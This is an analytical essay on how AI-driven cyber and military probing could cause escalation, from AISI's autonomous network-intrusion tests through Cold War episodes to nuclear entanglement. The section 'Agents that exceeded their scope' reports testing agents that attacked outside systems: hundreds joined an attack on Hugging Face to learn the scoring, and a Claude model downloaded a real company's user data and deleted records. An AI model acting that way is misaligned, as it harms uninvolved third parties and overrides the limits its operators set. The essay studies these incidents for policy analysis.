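The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how far an agent could get with no human help. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no planted way in. The agents had to take administrative control of the company's research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. The figures below come from Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

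| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to resist attack for much longer. It was only in April that a model first completed one of the institute's earlier simulations, of an attack on a small and weakly defended network.

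Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of reliability on this network. If the true success rate were 78%, all twelve runs would succeed only about one time in twenty. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because the conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. It was small, with no real users and no cloud services, and a setup error let the agents reach internal systems more easily than AISI intended.

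Results were more mixed in tests against real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category. A well-run military network may be closer in difficulty to that top category than to Zero Energy, and people would be monitoring it.

The AISI result nevertheless bears on Hoffman's argument in two ways. If an agent can break into a hardened network within a day, a state has less reason to break in years ahead. But the slowness of cyber operations has also limited escalation. Hoffman cites Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who argue that these operations are poor tools for immediate retaliation because they take so long to prepare. An agent that needs 15 hours instead of several months would weaken that limit, and a government under pressure to respond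 might have an option that its predecessors lacked.

### Agents that exceeded their scope

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that agents took part even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Many had mistakenly been given impossible exercises. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

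In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, which was untrue because of a setup error, and were not told which systems were in scope. One model attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. In its reasoning, the model identified the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise because it was reachable. When researchers reran parts of the case with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

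Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in AISI's own testing, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a setup error is not the whole explanation.

It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. In its first search, Anthropic checked about 141,000 records of runs that might have reached the internet and found six in which a model had attacked outside systems, or about one in 23,500. The rate may be much higher among runs that were connected. When Anthropic simulated the most serious incident, the model involved took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. An agent may therefore stay within bounds for thousands of runs and then repeatedly exceed them when a particular situation arises.

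None of these agents worked for a government, but a state's hacking agents would likewise have orders to break in and no safeguards against doing so. Suppose that a government tells an agent to copy files from a rival defence ministry's personnel office, and the agent finds a connection from there to an air-defence headquarters and follows it. The government intended only routine espionage, but the rival finds an intruder in the headquarters and cannot see the orders that were supposed to keep the agent out.

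Nobody in the first government chose to enter the headquarters, so any escalation that followed would be accidental on that side. But the government would struggle to prove this, because a government caught preparing an attack would also say that its software had exceeded its instructions. The rival might still believe it, as Britain accepted Russia's explanation that a malfunction caused the missile release over the Black Sea in 2022. However, that missile had harmed nobody and the danger had passed, whereas an intruder in a headquarters might have left other ways back in.

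The government might not know what its agent had done. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026, and the company identified it only in August. A government with a similar delay could deny an intrusion in good faith, and its rival, which had evidence of the intrusion, would conclude that it was lying.

Working out why an agent acted takes even longer. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed they were attacking a simulation. By September, after studying the complete record, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic needed weeks and the complete record to revise its view, so a victim with only its own network logs has little chance of judging intent during a crisis.

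### Why hacking has rarely led to fighting

The historical record is the best evidence against this worry. As Hoffman acknowledges, cyber operations between states have rarely provoked a forceful response, and most have stayed well below the level likely to trigger retaliation. After the SolarWinds operation, the United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats. Hoffman cites work by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, and by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, to support the idea that cyber operations can even ease a crisis by giving a leader who feels obliged to respond a less provocative option than firing missiles.

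Several features of hacking help to explain the restraint, and automation affects them differently. Most intrusions copy information without breaking anything. That will remain true of automated spying as long as the agents do what their operators want, but they may not, as with the model that deleted a company's records. Governments also expect to be spied on, and more frequent intrusions may only make each one seem more routine, as can happen with repeated flights along a border.

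Secrecy has helped too, because a government that discovers an intrusion privately can choose to say nothing. Governments may have that choice less often now that private companies run many of the networks and AI developers can see parts of a campaign in their own records. Anthropic, not a government, announced the 2025 operation and named China as its sponsor.

The record also reflects decisions by the people who ran the operations. If they avoided the most dangerous targets, such as networks connected to nuclear command, their caution explains some of the restraint that followed. If an agent enters a network its operators would have avoided, there is less reason to expect the victim to show restraint.

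A record drawn mostly from peacetime does not settle what would happen in a crisis. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, whose work Hoffman builds on, argue that cyber operations may be stabilising in some conditions but may speed up the path to war once a crisis has begun. They also point out that the competition has intensified over three decades, so past restraint may not last.

Governments have already tolerated a great deal of espionage without fighting over it, so their restraint will probably survive faster and wider automated spying in peacetime. There is much less reason to expect restraint when two states are close to war and one finds the other's software inside its military networks. At that point, what the intruder has taken matters less than whether the defender still trusts its radars and communications to work the next day.

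## How the probed side reads a probe

Between 1981 and 1983 the Soviet Union repeatedly had to judge why American ships and aircraft were approaching its borders, while its intelligence services were looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Although people carried out all of this probing without learning systems, the period is still one of the best-documented examples of how a nervous state interprets probing. Historians disagree about how nervous Soviet leaders were.

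### Flights designed to unsettle

In mid-February 1981, a few weeks after Ronald Reagan became president, American aircraft began flying towards Soviet airspace and turning back at the last minute. In *A Cold War Conundrum*, the CIA historian Fischer (1997) describes bombers flying over the North Pole until Soviet radars came on, and fighter-bombers testing the defences in Europe and Asia. There could be several flights in a week, then none, then more a few weeks later. Planners varied the timing to unsettle Soviet commanders and keep them guessing. They also wanted to find gaps in Soviet early warning, and hoped the first flights would deter Moscow from sending troops into Poland, where the Solidarity movement was challenging the communist government.

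The evidence for these flights comes mainly from former officials quoted in a 1994 book by Peter Schweizer. One of them, Fred Iklé, recalled that officials deliberately kept no written records. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, cites a declassified history by the US National Security Agency that supports their account. According to that history, the operations were "calculated to induce paranoia, and they did".

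The US Navy ran similar operations. In August and September 1981 a fleet of 83 American, British, Canadian and Norwegian ships passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain undetected by the Soviet Union. The ships kept radio silence, jammed radars and transmitted false signals. Navy fighters then practised attacking Soviet reconnaissance aircraft as they refuelled in the air, and four of the ships spent nine days near the Kola Peninsula, an important Soviet military area. Both sides learned that the Americans could get past Soviet surveillance, which gave the Soviets reason to expect heavier losses if the United States struck first.

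A learning system might produce the same irregular pattern for a different reason. Defenders prepare for flights they expect, so a program measuring their normal reactions would get more accurate results by varying its timing at random. This could unsettle the defenders even if nobody had instructed the program to do so.

### What RYAN looked for

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed conference of its officers that their main task was to detect any preparations for a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. The resulting programme was called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

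Fischer suggested that RYAN may have been a response to the American flights, which had begun three months earlier, but later evidence makes such a simple explanation unlikely. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer trace the work to 1979, when a KGB institute began looking for ways to detect preparations for a Western first strike. In February 1980, Andropov told the East German spy chief Markus Wolf that nuclear war might be a real threat. The flights cannot have started the work, though they may have made it more urgent.

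Testing that possibility would require comparing the dates of particular flights with the dates of Soviet decisions. American intelligence analysts acknowledged in 1984 that nobody had made a detailed comparison. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review for the White House by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, states that the board had not made one either.

There is better evidence that the Soviet Union was alarmed by the Pershing II missiles that the United States was about to deploy in West Germany. In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its station chiefs a standing order to watch for preparations for an attack. It explicitly linked the order to the missiles, which it calculated could reach targets in the Soviet Union within four to six minutes. Officers were to watch military bases, government offices and the stocks in blood banks. Headquarters also warned that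 NATO might disguise an attack as an exercise. The Soviet Union had itself used exercises to cover the movement of its troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968.

Stations had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described the result as a vicious circle. Moscow asked for alarming information, so officers sent it even though they did not believe it. Moscow then became alarmed and asked for more. Reports from ten capitals could therefore look like independent warnings even though the same order had prompted them all.

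### From the Kuril Islands to Flight 007

In April 1983 the US Pacific Fleet began an exercise in the north-west Pacific with 40 ships and three aircraft carrier groups. The fleet came within 720 kilometres of the Kamchatka Peninsula, and Navy aircraft flew a simulated bombing run over Zeleny, a small island near Japan that the Soviet Union held and Japan claimed. The Soviet government protested that American aircraft had flown up to 32 kilometres into its airspace and stayed for as long as 20 minutes.

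Staff of the US Joint Chiefs conceded internally that carrier aircraft had probably flown over the island chain. The State Department still rejected the protest, saying the United States did not recognise the island as Soviet. Fischer dates the overflight to 6 April, but the National Security Archive dates the protest to 3 April, so at least one date must be wrong. Also in early April, two Soviet aircraft flew over an Alaskan island, the first such overflight by a Soviet bomber since 1969.

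Soviet fighters had failed to intercept the American aircraft because fog grounded the nearest ones and others lacked the extra fuel tanks needed to give chase. Soviet air defences in the region went on alert for the rest of the spring and summer, and some senior officers were transferred, reprimanded or dismissed. There are also second-hand reports of a new order or law requiring commanders to destroy intruders. Even without such an order, a local commander now had reason to worry more about missing an intruder than about firing at the wrong aircraft.

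On 1 September 1983, Korean Air Lines Flight 007, bound from New York to Seoul, strayed over Kamchatka and then Sakhalin. Soviet air defences tracked it for more than an hour. A fighter shot it down as it was leaving Soviet airspace for the second time, killing all 269 people on board. American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft routinely flew a similar path, and the Soviets apparently took the airliner for one of them. Reagan called the shootdown "an act of barbarism". American intelligence agencies later agreed that the Soviets probably had not known it was an airliner.

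The overflight in April plausibly contributed to the disaster, because it put the same air defences on alert and embarrassed their commanders, but this is an inference. In 1978, three years before the American probes began, Soviet fighters had already fired on a Korean airliner that strayed over the Kola Peninsula, killing two passengers. Some of the radars in the region may also have been out of order in 1983.

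In a secret memorandum afterwards, the Soviet Defence Ministry and the KGB told the Politburo, the country's top decision-making body, that the United States had sent the airliner partly to collect data on air defences in the Far East. They had mistaken a navigation error for a probe, and they kept to that interpretation even in private. Years later, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, asked his American counterpart why the United States had used a Korean airliner as a spy plane.

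Soviet leaders could still correct a dangerous policy. In November the Politburo decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down a foreign aircraft that strayed in the same way, according to *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020).

### How dangerous was Able Archer 83?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff held an exercise called Able Archer 83 to rehearse the procedures for using nuclear weapons. It was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters practise sending and receiving orders without moving large forces. Able Archer came at the end of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of exercises that did involve troops.

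The Soviet Union put some air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, along with part of its missile forces. General Viktor Yesin, who worked at the missile forces' headquarters, recalled receiving updates every six to eight hours. He said that Soviet officers knew NATO was holding an exercise but could not rule out a strike. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for US air forces in Europe, noticed the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board credited the officers in charge with good instincts, since nobody had briefed them on how fearful Moscow might be.

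The board concluded that in 1983 the United States may have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It criticised intelligence analysts who had confidently dismissed the Soviet fears as propaganda. Fischer also thought the fears were genuine, but suspected that Able Archer had made a stronger impression on the White House than on the Kremlin.

Miles doubts that there was any acute danger. The idea that Able Archer nearly caused a war depends heavily on Gordievsky's memory of a telegram that no historian has found. Czechoslovak and East German intelligence reports described the exercise accurately and calmly, and an East German spy inside NATO saw no sign of preparations for war. RYAN was also unfinished. A month before the exercise, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence service had told the East Germans that its central decisions were still to come. Miles adds that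 the Politburo did not deal with Able Archer at its next two meetings.

The Politburo's silence is weak evidence, because Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was seriously ill and governing partly from his hospital bed. RYAN's computers may not have been ready, but some KGB stations were already sending their fortnightly reports. Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister and a Politburo member, also complained publicly on 19 November that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to tell from real deployments. That could have been propaganda, but a confidential General Staff journal repeated the point in February.

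Miles's best evidence is that the alert ended on 9 November, the day NATO's scenario moved to the use of nuclear weapons. A government that expected the exercise to conceal a nuclear strike would hardly have relaxed then.

Soviet leaders most likely feared for several years that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first, but did not expect an attack that week. Andropov told the East German security minister in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one, then added that he might be wrong. In his contribution to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Fischer admitted that the stark tone of the KGB cables had once mesmerised him, and called for a more balanced view.

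The Soviet Union also had unusually good ways of checking whether its fears were justified. It had access to a spy at NATO headquarters and years of experience with similar exercises, and it monitored the communications circuits that NATO would use to order a nuclear strike. A state without this information would have had less reason to stay calm.

### One campaign, many warnings

A simple calculation shows how a defender can become too alarmed. Suppose that a government puts the chance of an imminent attack at 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. It then sees a squadron flying straight at its border, something it believes to be ten times likelier before an attack than at other times. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply to odds:

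new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the signal is before an attack.

The odds become 10 to 99, a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. An attack is still unlikely because peaceful days vastly outnumber days before an attack and so produce most of the alarming flights.

If a second squadron appears and the government treats it as separate evidence, it multiplies the odds by ten again and gets 100 to 99, or about 50%. But if both squadrons were flying the same exercise plan, the second was bound to follow the first whether or not an attack was coming. Its appearance adds no information, and the right estimate is still 9%.

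| Signals seen | Belief if the government treats them as independent | Correct belief if one plan produced them all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| One | 9% | 9% |
| Two | 50% | 9% |
| Three | 91% | 9% |

Most real signals fall between these extremes. Suppose a second squadron follows the first 95% of the time before an attack and 80% of the time otherwise. The second squadron is only about 1.2 times as likely before an attack, so seeing it raises the probed side's estimate of the chance of attack from 9% to about 11%.

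The mistake is serious even when each signal is weak. Suppose a defender sees 30 flights and treats each as independent evidence that is 1.2 times as likely before an attack as at other times. Its estimate of the chance of an attack rises from 1% to 71%. An automated campaign could easily produce 30 linked flights. One official might start the program, and the software might then find an approach that makes radars switch on and use the same approach at other bases. Several commanders would send headquarters similar warnings, which would seem to confirm one another.

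Able Archer and the exercises around it could have caused this kind of double counting. In his part of *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Nate Jones identifies several KGB warning signs that these exercises would have set off, including the movement of troops by transport aircraft, the use of chemical protective clothing, and changes in communications. These signs all had the same cause, but the KGB list that Jones used dates from November 1984, so it does not establish that anyone added them up during the exercise.

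A long list of warning signs also produces alarms by chance. The KGB's list had 292 signs by 1986. If each had a 2% chance of looking abnormal in an ordinary week, about six would look abnormal each week on average. Analysts would need to know that average to judge whether eight abnormal signs in a week was a lot.

### Did a computer count the signs of an attack?

RYAN used a computer model to compare the strength of the two superpowers, while KGB officers checked a separate list of signs of an attack, largely by observation. Some accounts mistakenly combine the two and describe RYAN as a computer that counted these signs and warned the Kremlin.

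According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s, and about 200 employees fed it economic, military and political data. It scored Soviet power on a scale where American power was 100. KGB analysts considered 60 safe and 40 critical. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

The board had not seen the individual data, but nothing in its description suggests that the model counted American probes. The KGB assumed that the United States might attack if it became strong enough, so it treated a low score, which indicated Soviet vulnerability, as a warning about American intentions. A weak Soviet economy could therefore make an attack look more likely even if American plans had not changed.

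The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers, but it could not tell how much the model influenced their decisions. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, was sceptical of such Soviet systems, pointing out that American warning computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks.

The KGB hoped to use computers to analyse the list of warning signs. But Schaefer and colleagues found no evidence that the KGB had settled how much weight each sign should carry, or how many would amount to a prediction of war. East German files refer to software problems that apparently remained unsolved. RYAN therefore reflects an early ambition to have a machine add up signs of an attack, but there is no good evidence that a machine was doing so in 1983.

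### The spiral of mistrust

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis describes how two states that both want security can make each other more hostile. One state arms or manoeuvres to protect itself. It knows it means no harm and assumes its rival knows this too. When the frightened rival responds in kind, the first state sees aggression, because it does not realise it gave the rival anything to fear.

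Much of what happened in 1983 fits this pattern. American officials saw their exercises as an answer to larger Soviet ones, while Soviet officials saw them as preparations for an attack. The Soviet Union tightened its air defences and shot down an airliner. Reagan presented the shootdown as proof of what the Soviet system was like. He also used it to win support in Congress for military spending, including a new nuclear missile, and Soviet leaders took this as further evidence that the United States had planned the incident.

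Jervis contrasts the spiral with a second pattern, in which one state really is aggressive and takes restraint for weakness. Firmness helps against such a state but makes a spiral worse. The two patterns are hard to tell apart, because a frightened state and an aggressive one may both put their forces on alert.

The advisory board recommended that analysts keep several explanations open and judge each by how likely it is and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts see a 20% chance that a rival's fear is genuine. If ignoring a genuine fear would cause 100 units of harm and needless restraint would cause 5, then the expected harm is 20 from ignoring the fear (20% of 100) and 4 from restraint (80% of 5). Restraint is the better choice even though the fear is probably not genuine. Different estimates of harm could reverse the answer, but leaders cannot make this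 comparison if analysts report only the most likely explanation.

A probing system that learns from its results could add to the spiral by misreading reactions to its own probes. If its flights put a rival's missile crews on alert, the next flight will record more active radars. If the software treats the extra radars as a sign of growing hostility and recommends closer monitoring, the additional flights will cause more alerts. To avoid this, the software would need to estimate what the rival would have done without the probes, which usually means stopping them for a while.

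### When alarms stop alarming

Frequent probing can also make each probe less alarming. In the calculation above, the first squadron raised the chance of an attack to 9% because such flights were ten times as likely before an attack as in peacetime. If similar squadrons come every week in peacetime, that ratio falls towards one, and another squadron gives the defender almost no evidence of an attack. The defender is right to react less, but a rival can then hide a real attack among the routine flights.

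Egypt took advantage of this in 1973 by repeatedly holding exercises and calling up reservists near the Suez Canal. Israel raised its readiness at considerable expense that spring, and no attack came. When Egyptian forces gathered again in the autumn, Israeli military intelligence largely explained the build-up as another exercise. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. Israel was also surprised because its analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could threaten Israel's air bases.

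A defender in this position has no easy solution. If one wave of probes in 500 conceals an attack, a government that mobilises every time will do so unnecessarily 499 times, while one that never mobilises will be unprepared for the attack. The defender can look for signs that are harder to fake, such as the movement of ammunition and field hospitals, but a determined attacker can move those during exercises as well.

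Whether probing alarms a defender or dulls its vigilance probably depends on how much the probes vary. The American flights of 1981 came at irregular intervals, and officials who ran the programme believed the flights unsettled the Soviets. Egypt's exercises became familiar, as drones pre-programmed to fly the same route every night probably would. A learning system gains less information each time it repeats a flight, which favours new routes and formations and may keep the defender alarmed for longer. No experiment or historical case has tested this directly.

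A defender's software may also learn to classify everything as harmless if engineers train it on thousands of harmless probing flights and no attacks.

### Who ordered the probe?

It can be hard to tell who ordered a probe even when people carry it out. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that American commanders in the early 1980s had wide freedom in exercising their forces, and heard that some used that freedom more aggressively than others. A Soviet analyst who assumed that the president had approved every manoeuvre would have seen more purpose in them than there was.

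When a learning system plans the flights, a leader might approve the programme and its limits without knowing about any particular flight. The software could select a route that looked like the start of an attack because it predicted that radars there would respond. If the rival's leader telephoned to ask who had ordered the flight, the true answer might be that nobody had. The software's records could support that answer, but sharing them would also reveal what the prober had learned about the rival's defences.

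Governments would also find it harder to send messages with their forces. When the United States flew aircraft towards Soviet borders to discourage an invasion of Poland, the warning depended on Soviet leaders believing that somebody in Washington had decided to send it. Such a warning is weaker if software might have chosen the flights. A pause in probing becomes ambiguous too, because it could be a gesture of goodwill, or the software could have stopped because further probes there would yield no new information.

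This doubt could make a defender less alarmed. If the defender knows that a rival's software often flies attack-like routes in peacetime, it may treat such a route as only twice as likely before an attack as at other times, instead of ten times. A 1% estimate of the chance of attack then rises to 2% instead of 9%. But the defender also becomes more likely to miss real preparations, and the doubt reduces alarm only if the defender knows that software is choosing the routes. States usually keep such programmes secret, so the defender may assume that a person chose each one.

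Doubt can also give both governments a way to back down, as it did for Britain and Russia after the Black Sea missile release of 2022. A government that wanted to avoid a fight could accept that a drone had malfunctioned, but the explanation becomes less believable each time its rival uses it. It may fail even the first time, as the Soviet response to Flight 007 suggests. The airliner's crew had gone off course by accident, but Soviet officials who had spent two years watching American aircraft test their defences were convinced that somebody had sent the plane there deliberately.

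## When probing touches nuclear forces

A probe aimed at conventional defences can also touch a state's nuclear forces, because the two often share bases, radars, satellites and communication links. The prober may have no interest in nuclear weapons and may not know they are involved. No probe is publicly known to have led to nuclear use, so the concern rests mainly on theories about how attacks in a conventional war could make it nuclear. Recent strikes on Russian and Pakistani targets offer a partial test of those theories.

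### NATO and the Soviet missile submarines

In the 1980s the Soviet Union planned to keep many of its nuclear missile submarines in the Barents Sea, north of Norway, and to guard them with ships, aircraft and attack submarines. Western navies called this protected area a bastion. As long as some of the missile submarines survived, no enemy could destroy the whole Soviet arsenal in a first strike.

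The US Navy wanted to send its attack submarines into the bastion during a conventional war. Stefanick (1986) explained that one aim was to keep Soviet attack submarines at home protecting the missile submarines, so that they could not sink NATO's supply ships in the Atlantic. The U.S. Naval Institute's *No bastions bear round 2* (1985) argued that American submarines could enter the bastions at will. *US maritime strategy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said that other NATO operations around northern Norway could also have endangered Soviet bases and early-warning sites.

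Posen set out the danger in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) and the book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992). Each missile submarine that NATO sank would have left the Soviet Union less able to retaliate, whatever NATO's reason for sinking it. In a later interview with Filipoff, *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, Posen says such attacks would have turned the conventional phase of the war into the start of a campaign against Soviet nuclear forces. Moscow might then have used nuclear weapons to warn the United States off.

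The part of the plan most like probing came before any fighting. Soviet missile submarines were much easier to find if American submarines could follow them out of port, so Posen feared that the Navy would ask to rush its submarines into the Barents Sea during a crisis. They would have gone to gain information, but their arrival would have sped up the crisis and might have started a war.

Supporters of the plan replied that it would have surprised nobody. Perse's *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* (1986) found that American officials had often said the Soviet Union expected such attacks and was ready for them. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Nonnuclear warfare* (1987) added that the Soviet Union openly planned to attack Western missile submarines too. Posen agrees that Soviet leaders knew to expect attacks on their own submarines. But a government can expect an attack on its nuclear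 forces and still refuse to tolerate it, and expecting one may make it quicker to treat an ambiguous sonar contact as the start of that attack.

In peacetime, even collisions between submarines have ended quietly. In February 1992 the American submarine USS Baton Rouge hit a Russian attack submarine in the Barents Sea. A year later USS Grayling struck a Russian missile submarine in the same sea. Both vessels got home, and President Clinton expressed regret to President Yeltsin. Neither government was expecting a war at the time, so the collisions are weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis. Brooks, a former American submarine commander, discusses a Russian analyst's concern that the United States might still be able to trail Russia's missile submarines.

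### Three routes to nuclear use

James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, extended Posen's argument from weapons to the systems that leaders use to detect attacks and send orders. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) focuses mainly on dual-use systems, which serve both nuclear and conventional operations. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear missiles and help defences intercept conventional ones. An enemy that attacked them to win a conventional battle could also weaken American nuclear command as a side effect. Acton describes three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear use.

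The first danger is crisis instability. Suppose American aircraft destroy a Chinese air-defence radar so that they can operate near the coast, but the radar also helped protect nuclear missiles. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is trying to destroy their nuclear forces and that the missiles will be next. They could threaten nuclear use, move mobile launchers out of their bases or, in the worst case, fire while they still can. The United States might mistake the moving launchers for preparations to attack, which would give it a reason to strike first.

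The second route is misinterpreted warning. Suppose American defences are shooting down Russia's conventional missiles over Europe, and Russia attacks the early-warning system that guides those defences so that more of its missiles get through. American leaders conclude that Russia is preparing a limited nuclear strike on the United States, and respond to the nuclear attack they expect. This misunderstanding could cause escalation even if they did not fear losing their own nuclear weapons.

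Acton calls the third route the damage-limitation window. American strategy aims to reduce the harm from a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles before launch and intercepting some of the rest. Both tasks depend on satellites and other sensors. If China began to disable those sensors in a conventional war, American leaders might fear that they could no longer limit the damage if the war later turned nuclear. They would then have a reason to act while the sensors still worked. Acton thinks such operations would almost certainly fail to limit the damage much, but leaders might not know this or might still be reluctant to forgo them.

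*Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018) describes nuclear use as possible on each route, but other responses as more likely. The United States might instead threaten to use nuclear weapons, or send conventional forces to destroy anti-satellite weapons deep inside China or Russia. Such strikes could still widen a war that both sides were trying to keep limited.

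### How a probe could start the sequence

Acton's three routes to escalation usually begin with an attack, but a probe leaves the radar or network working, so it can only change what the defender expects to happen next. That may be enough to lead to escalation by the third route, because Acton notes that Washington could fear losing its chance to limit the damage merely from worrying that China might attack American sensors. A probe could lead to escalation by the other two routes only if it looked like preparation for an attack.

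A group of drones might approach a Russian early-warning radar to measure how quickly nearby missile batteries respond. Even if the prober cares only about the batteries, Russian officers would see somebody testing the defences of a radar that would warn them of an American nuclear strike.

How alarming such probing is depends on what else is happening. *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), a collection of Russian and Chinese views, explains that the loss of Russia's early-warning satellites might lead Moscow to begin the sequence for launching its long-range missiles. Moscow would probably not launch them until ground radars confirmed an attack or were themselves destroyed. Drones around one of those radars would therefore be far more alarming if Russia had just lost contact with its satellites. Russian drones near an American warning radar in Alaska or Greenland could mislead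 the United States into thinking that Russia was preparing to blind American missile defences before a nuclear strike.

The cybersecurity dilemma is more dangerous in a communication network that also carries orders to nuclear forces. A hacker may want only to track conventional troops, but the defender would have to wonder whether an order to retaliate would still get through. Acton warns that a state could mistake spying inside its early-warning system for a destructive attack.

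Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who wrote the Chinese chapter of *Entanglement*, think that discovering such a probe could make China fear for its nuclear forces, which could make it quicker to escalate in a crisis.

An uncrewed underwater vessel might follow submarines to record their sounds. Zhao and Li point out that some of these vessels can threaten both attack and missile submarines, so China could fear for its nuclear forces even if the United States was looking only for attack submarines. A large fleet of uncrewed vessels could also keep up the kind of search that Posen expected only in a crisis. However, many of today's uncrewed vessels are slow and have short-range sensors, and a nuclear-powered submarine can easily outrun them. They are more likely to find submarines near ports and in narrow waters than to trail them across an ocean.

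### Why a learning system might keep returning to nuclear sites

A learning system may fail to detect that a target serves nuclear forces. Its sensors can record a radar's signal and a battery's response time, but not whose orders pass through the cable next to the radar. Governments often keep this secret. An experienced officer might guess it from the unusual number of guards, but the software will not do so unless somebody has trained or programmed it to.

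The software could still end up concentrating on nuclear sites. Suppose a prober has 100 sites to test, two of which serve nuclear forces. Because those two matter so much, each responds strongly to 90% of probes, compared with 10% for each ordinary site. The software treats a strong response as valuable data and returns only to the sites that gave one.

| Stage | Ordinary sites left, on average | Nuclear-linked sites left, on average | Nuclear-linked share |
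|---|---|---|---|
| Before probing | 98 | 2 | 2% |
| After one round | 9.8 | 1.8 | 16% |
| After two rounds | 0.98 | 1.62 | 62% |

In this invented example, most of the targets remaining after two rounds serve nuclear forces, although the software has no category for nuclear sites. The example assumes that a site's second response does not depend on its first. The effect would weaken or reverse if defenders deliberately avoided responding around their most important sites. But officers guarding a nuclear warning radar may not want to ignore an approaching drone, because it could be carrying explosives.

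A rival might respond to a probe with a nuclear precaution, such as moving its mobile missiles or sending its missile submarines to sea. A person would probably recognise the danger and stop, but software that scores probes by how rare and informative the responses are could rank that probe as its best so far and recommend repeating it.

The prober's government could give the software a list of places to avoid. This would work well for Russia's large early-warning radars, which are fixed and easy to see in satellite photographs. It would work less well for shared cables, mobile headquarters and submarines. Changes in weapons can also draw probers towards systems they used to leave alone. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), Acton gives the example of long-range gliding weapons with conventional warheads. If the United States deployed them, Russia's early-warning satellites would probably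 be its best means of detecting their launch. Those satellites, which may previously have had no part in a conventional war, would then become useful targets in one.

### How China and Russia see the danger

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge applied Posen's reasoning to a war between the United States and China in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017). American attacks on China's missiles, air defences, submarines and headquarters could weaken its nuclear forces even if the United States wanted only to win the conventional war. Talmadge argues that the danger would come from this damage combined with how Chinese leaders interpreted it. With good reason to assume the worst in wartime, they could conclude that the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear forces, and see limited nuclear use as their least bad option despite China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

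Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, doubt that China would respond in this way. They note that China kept its nuclear warheads under tight central control, did not routinely give them to operational units and lacked a strong early-warning system. If its missiles came under attack, China could hide the mobile ones in tunnels and continue fighting with conventional weapons. Some of this may be changing. Acton wrote in 2019 that China seemed to be considering a policy of launching its missiles before an incoming attack arrived. Under that policy, China would depend on its warning sensors, so interfering with them would be more dangerous.

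Zhao and Li consider the risk real and growing but less serious than many foreign experts believe. They report that most Chinese experts have complete faith in the no-first-use promise, and that some suspect American warnings about escalation are meant to discourage China from modernising its forces. According to Zhao and Li, protecting conventional forces was not China's original reason for mixing them with nuclear ones, but China has since noticed that the mixture may deter attacks and is reluctant to separate the two.

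Chinese plans could also alarm the United States. Some Chinese experts have argued for destroying American early-warning satellites in a conventional war so that China's conventional missiles could get through. If China did so, Washington might think it was preparing to fire nuclear missiles, which is Acton's second route.

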